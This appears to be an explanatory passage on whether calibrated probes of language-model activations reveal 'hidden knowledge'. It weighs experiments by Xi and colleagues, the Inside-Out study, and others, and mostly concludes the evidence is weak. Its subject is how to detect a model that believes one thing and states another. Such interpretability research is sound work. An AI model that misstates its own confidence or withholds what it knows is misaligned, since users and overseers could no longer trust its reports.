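Suppose a model states 95% confidence in an answer and a calibrated probe gives it 0.60. The probe was trained on labels that record whether answers are correct, so 0.60 estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. It does not show that the model privately doubts the answer, because the estimate can use evidence that has nothing to do with belief. If the activation encodes that a question concerns an obscure person, and the model is usually wrong about obscure people, a good probe will give a low probability however firmly the model holds its answer.

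The argument for hidden knowledge is that the probe's forecast uses only information inside the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal state ranks answers better than every score computed from its output. In the three language models tested, the internal scores measured more knowledge than every output-based measure tried, with an average relative gap of 40%. Because the definition is about ranking, a difference in ECE between a probe and stated confidence is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

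Xi and colleagues had a model answer questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained an earlier version of the same model on the results. On the three unfamiliar question sets, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. They also tried training on the share of sampled answers to each question that were correct. This share estimated accuracy better than the probe did, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score was easier to learn because it reflects information already in the model's activations. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to report this information, but not that the original model was withholding it.

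The main reply is that much of the probe's success comes from recognising which questions the model can answer, not which answers are right. Xi and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, the Qwen probe's AUROC fell from 0.948 overall to 0.743 within questions. Pooled over the four sets, the probe scored 0.650 within questions, and counting how often the model gave each answer scored 0.637. For Ministral, counting did better than the probe, 0.669 against 0.637. Counting uses only the model's output, so by the *Inside-Out* definition these probes offer little evidence of hidden knowledge in Qwen and none in Ministral. The two studies used different models and methods, and a different function of the model's internal states might still do better.

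Choosing answers gave a similar result. When choosing among 32 answers per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. A probe that could detect the model's knowledge of the correct answer should have come closer to that figure.

Bao and colleagues raise two further doubts. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a truth probe may detect what people widely accept, which only partly overlaps with the truth. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark addressed the second doubt by changing activations along a probe's direction, which changed the model's output. That is better evidence that the model uses the information than any calibration result, but it does not establish that the model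 believes one thing and says another.

Stated confidence may not measure belief either. Kumaran, cited by Xi and colleagues, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A gap between stated confidence and the probe's probability could therefore come from the model's habit of writing high numbers, a probe that is miscalibrated on that topic, or knowledge that the model does not express.

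When a model is consistently wrong, the probe's probability and the model's stated confidence can both be too high. In the multiple-choice experiment by Xi and colleagues, the probe gave an average probability of 0.67 to wrong answers that the model repeated in every order of the options. Comparing the probe's probability with stated confidence would not reveal such errors, so finding them requires labels from a source independent of the model.
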